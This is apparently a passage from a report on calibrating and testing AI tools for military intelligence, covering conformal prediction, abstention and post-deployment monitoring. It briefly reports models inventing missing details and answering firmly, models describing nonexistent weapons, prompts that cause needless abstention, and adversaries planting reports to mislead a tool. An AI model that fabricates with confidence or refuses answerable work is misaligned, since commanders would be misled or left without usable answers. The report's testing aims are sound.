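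Even the corrected confidence figures were too high in Cameroon. Answers with a corrected confidence of at least 90 percent should be right at least 90 percent of the time, but Mistral's were right 81 percent of the time and Gemma's 80 percent. In Nigeria, about 94 percent of both models' answers in this range were right.

One curve for all events can also hide errors that depend on who is involved. In Nigeria, Mistral was 22.5 percentage points less likely to recognise violence against civilians when state forces committed it. Adding "using excessive force" to a Nigerian report also changed the category the models assigned in 19 percent of cases, compared with 4 percent for neutral edits. Testers should therefore check the corrected figures separately for each kind of actor and source.

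Muki and Owolabi trained two models on 81,104 coded African events. These models were right 94 to 97 percent of the time, compared with 62 to 79 percent for the general models. If the training data did not include the test events, specialist training helped far more than any correction of the probabilities could.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of answers that should contain the true one a chosen share of the time, such as 90 percent. If an analyst wants to know whether the enemy's reserve is at the rail depot, the airfield, the port or the barracks, the method might give two of these locations instead of one.

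1. The tester sets aside 99 similar cases with known answers, none of which went into building the tool.
2. The model gives each possible answer a probability. The error score for a case is one minus the probability of the true answer, so a true answer that got 0.30 scores 0.70.
3. The tester sorts the 99 scores from lowest to highest and takes the 90th as the cut-off. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For a new case, the tool lists every answer whose score would be 0.85 or less, meaning every answer with a probability of at least 0.15. If the model gives the depot 0.60, the airfield 0.25, the port 0.10 and the barracks 0.05, the set is the depot and the airfield.

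If the new case is like the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The new score therefore has at least a 90 percent chance of being no higher than the 90th-lowest old score. This holds even if the model is poorly calibrated. An overconfident model often assigns a tiny probability to the correct answer, which raises the cut-off and makes the sets larger.

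The method needs a probability for every candidate. If the interface doesn't provide token probabilities, the tester can ask the model to state a probability for each one.

The 90 percent is an average over similar cases and over possible draws of the 99. For any one draw, the true rate can range from about 83 to 95 percent. The average can also hide failure on the cases that matter most. Randahl, Williams and Hegre (2024) found this in *Bin-Conditional Conformal Prediction of Fatalities from Armed Conflict*, using a statistical model from the VIEWS early-warning system. The model's 90 percent ranges contained the actual death toll in 92 percent of country-months overall, but in only 52 percent of those with deaths, compared with 98 percent of those without. The overall figure was high because about 87 percent of country-months had no deaths.

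Randahl and colleagues then calculated a separate cut-off for each band of death tolls. Coverage became about 90 percent for both quiet and violent months, but the ranges became wider. A defence tester can likewise calculate separate cut-offs for attacks and non-attacks, but only if there are enough past attacks to set one.

### When the guarantee no longer holds

The ranking argument fails if new cases differ systematically from the old ones. For example, an adversary who plants reports can lower the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, so the old cut-off excludes that answer too often.

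A new theatre can have the same effect. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, set the cut-off on one school or professional subject and tested it on another, for 272 pairs of subjects and 16 open models. The target coverage was 90 percent, but every model fell well below it on some pairs, and several fell below it on more than half. Giving more weight to old questions that resembled the new ones raised every model's median coverage, with only modestly larger answer sets. The method needs a batch of questions from the new theatre, though not their answers, and it can't help much if no old case resembles the new ones.

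Software changes can do as much damage. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) tested eight small models on the same questions while changing the temperature and the models' numerical precision. Coverage on a hard knowledge test averaged 90.2 percent when the settings matched those used to choose the cut-off, 63.9 percent when they differed, and 50.8 percent in the worst case. Using the largest cut-off from all the expected settings restores the guarantee for those settings, but not for an untested model version.

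When conditions drift gradually, adaptive methods change the target as outcomes arrive, so a run of misses makes the prediction sets larger. They can adjust only once outcomes are known, which in intelligence may take months. Basarkar, Kendall and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict Forecasting via Conformal Prediction for Markov Processes*, address the related problem that this month's fighting depends on last month's. Their method divides a country's record into blocks that start from the same state, such as "at war", and reorders the blocks to see whether a proposed future would look unusual. In their simulations, this worked better than standard conformal methods. They also note that the method has difficulty when a country's record contains only one state. This matters for warning because an unbroken record of peace contains no past outbreak to compare with a future one.

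Free text has no short list of candidate answers. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) address this by splitting a response into claims, scoring each one and deleting those that fall below a conformal cut-off. They could guarantee that 80 to 90 percent of responses were correct while keeping most of the original text. However, deleting a doubtful sentence from a military plan may make the plan seem more certain, so it is safer to keep the sentence and mark it as doubtful.

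### Risk, coverage and abstention

A set with several answers tells an analyst that the model can't settle the question. Abstention goes further and withholds the answer. To see what it gains, a tester ranks the answers by confidence and calculates the share of errors as the tool answers more of them. In this invented example, the 25 most confident answers contain one error, and the next three groups of 25 contain 4, 8 and 12:

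| Coverage (share answered) | Risk (share of those wrong) |
|---|---|
| 25% | 4% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 75% | 17% |
| 100% | 25% |

This is a risk-coverage curve. If the model's confidence were unrelated to whether its answers were right, the risk would be about 25 percent at every level of coverage. Recalibration that keeps the answers in the same order of confidence doesn't change the curve, only the confidence threshold below which the tool should not answer.

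Muki and Owolabi found that abstention improved accuracy much more for Mistral than for Llama. In Cameroon, Mistral was right on 69.5 percent of all events. When it answered only the 53 percent it was most confident about, its accuracy rose to 81.1 percent, but people would have to review the other 47 percent. Llama withheld 36 percent of its answers and improved only from 66.5 to 69.0 percent, so abstention created a lot of review work for very little gain in accuracy.

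### Do models abstain when they should?

A tool can rely on the model to say when it doesn't know, instead of using a threshold. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AbstentionBench* by giving 20 models more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some had no known answer, some rested on a false premise and others lacked a necessary detail. A military example of the last kind would be asking when a convoy will arrive without saying where it is.

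Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Two reasoning models abstained 24 percent less on average than their versions without reasoning training. They often expressed doubt in their reasoning, then invented the missing detail and gave a firm answer. A system prompt that described when to abstain helped and caused few needless abstentions.

Those models are now old, but the problem persisted into 2026. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested six frontier models on 6,069 instructions for robots, each paired with an image. The models abstained only 2.6 percent of the time when an instruction could refer to several objects, compared with 41.3 percent when the object was missing. In the GPT 5.4 family, more reasoning effort again reduced abstention, and model size had little effect.

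Prompts that encourage abstention can also make models withhold good answers. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) told models to list the available and missing evidence before deciding whether to answer. On questions about documents, the models abstained on 82.8 percent of the unanswerable questions but correctly answered only 46.4 percent of the answerable ones. A tester should report both figures, since a tool that always abstains would score perfectly on the first.

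A model's "I don't know" can also mean either that the question has no answer or that it is too hard for the model. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes a model that learned to abstain but did not distinguish between these cases. An intelligence staff needs that distinction because it should collect more information when the evidence can't settle a question, but may only need an analyst when the question is too hard for the model.

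Testers can easily check whether a model claims knowledge it doesn't have by asking about missiles or regiments that don't exist and counting how often it describes them. *PhantomBench* (2026) found that models' behaviour on invented concepts was a reliable guide to their behaviour on rare real ones.

### The cost of silence

A commander may have to act whether or not the model answers. By the figures above, the answers Mistral would have withheld in Cameroon were still right about 56 percent of the time, in a task with six possible categories, so discarding them would lose information. A commander who falls back on intuition instead may do even worse, given how overconfident the officials in Friedman's survey were.

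Whether to withhold an answer depends on what a review costs and how good the reviewer is. Suppose the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, a mistake costs $W$, a review costs $R$, and the reviewer is wrong a share $e$ of the time. Review is worthwhile when

$$(1-p-e)\,W>R.$$

If a mistake wastes ten hours of work and a review takes one hour, a perfect reviewer should check every answer with confidence below 90 percent, while a reviewer who is wrong 20 percent of the time should check only those below 70 percent. $R$ should also include delay, which may be its largest part in a crisis.

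Withholding an answer is especially risky in a warning system, because staff may take the lack of a warning to mean there is no threat. When nobody has time to review a case, the tool should show its corrected probability, the base rate and the most important missing fact, with a clear notice that the answer falls below the usual standard. It should withhold the answer only when its estimate is no better than the base rate.

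### What readers do with the number

A well-calibrated probability helps only if it leads to better decisions, and people don't always use probabilities as intended. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* reports an experiment in which 300 novices judged whether images showed cancerous blood cells. They practised with feedback, then saw predictions from an image classifier that was right about 94 percent of the time, then worked alone. One group saw the classifier's original probabilities, which were too cautious, another saw recalibrated probabilities, and a third saw only the predicted category.

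Only the group that saw the cautious figures became better calibrated. Its calibration error, measured by the reliability component of the Brier score, fell from 0.063 to 0.041. These participants didn't become better than the others at telling the cells apart. They apparently copied the classifier's general level of caution, which suited novices who had started out far too confident.

This result does not justify showing commanders miscalibrated probabilities. The participants were novices who worked on one visual task for about an hour, and the experiment measured what they did after the classifier was removed. The paper also cites evidence that people can decide more accurately with an AI's help when its probabilities are more extreme. The result matters more for training, because officers who practise with a very accurate and therefore highly confident tool may carry that confidence over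 to their unaided judgments.

Other studies suggest that people defer too much. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* describes research from Wharton in which people relied on a language model's judgment even when they knew it was wrong. In a Princeton study, a popular chatbot's default replies made people more confident without bringing them closer to the truth. As Defense One describes them, neither result comes from officers using a calibrated tool. The article also reports little evidence that the Pentagon monitors how AI affects its users' judgment.

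Lowering a model's stated confidence from 90 to 75 percent changes a decision only if the commander's threshold for acting lies between those figures. A commander who requires 80 percent confidence to board a ship should now wait, while one who requires 60 percent should still board. The National War College survey suggests that officers respond to differences of about that size, but its figures came from human analysts and were easy to notice in a short description. A corrected figure may have no effect if the paragraph beside it still says "almost certainly".

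Changing the wording as well may solve that problem. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) estimates how confident a response would sound to readers, corrects that estimate and rewrites the text to match. Platt scaling consistently worked better for the correction than temperature scaling or isotonic regression.

A defence tester can measure how the correction affects decisions by giving half the officers the original report and half the corrected one, then recording whether they act, wait or ask for more intelligence. If the correction lowered the share who would board from 60 to 45 percent, a test with one decision per officer would need about 170 officers in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If the test includes cases where the model was right, it can also show whether the correction stops officers from acting when they should.

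### Keeping the correction up to date

A correction fitted once will become less accurate as the model, its sources and the war change. To refit it, the staff needs a log of every question, the model version and settings, the original and corrected probabilities, what the user saw and did, and the outcome. Saving only the corrected probability would make refitting much harder. The staff should also check how a random sample of ordinary judgments turned out, not only the ones that went wrong.

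Some events should trigger a new test immediately, including a change of theatre, a new kind of source, a new system prompt or evidence that an adversary has been feeding the tool information. For slower drift, staff can set a numerical limit. Suppose the tool's corrected confidence is 80 percent on each of 100 independent judgments. A calibrated tool would get 72 or fewer right only about 3 percent of the time, but if staff check a fresh batch every month, it would reach that limit at least once in about a third of years. A limit of 68 reduces this to about 4 percent of years, but staff would take longer to detect a small decline.

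The rule for a new model version should be stricter. The staff should stop relying on the old correction and any conformal guarantee the day the version changes. Doula and Mühlhäuser's results show that the same applies to new settings. The Pentagon's requirement to adopt frontier models within 30 days of release leaves too little time to collect many live outcomes. The staff therefore needs a bank of unpublished, resolved cases that it can run through a new version within days, and it should hold some back to check the refitted correction. Until the new version passes, the staff should keep using the old one if the vendor still offers it. Otherwise, the tool should label its probabilities "not yet calibrated" and send consequential judgments to an analyst.
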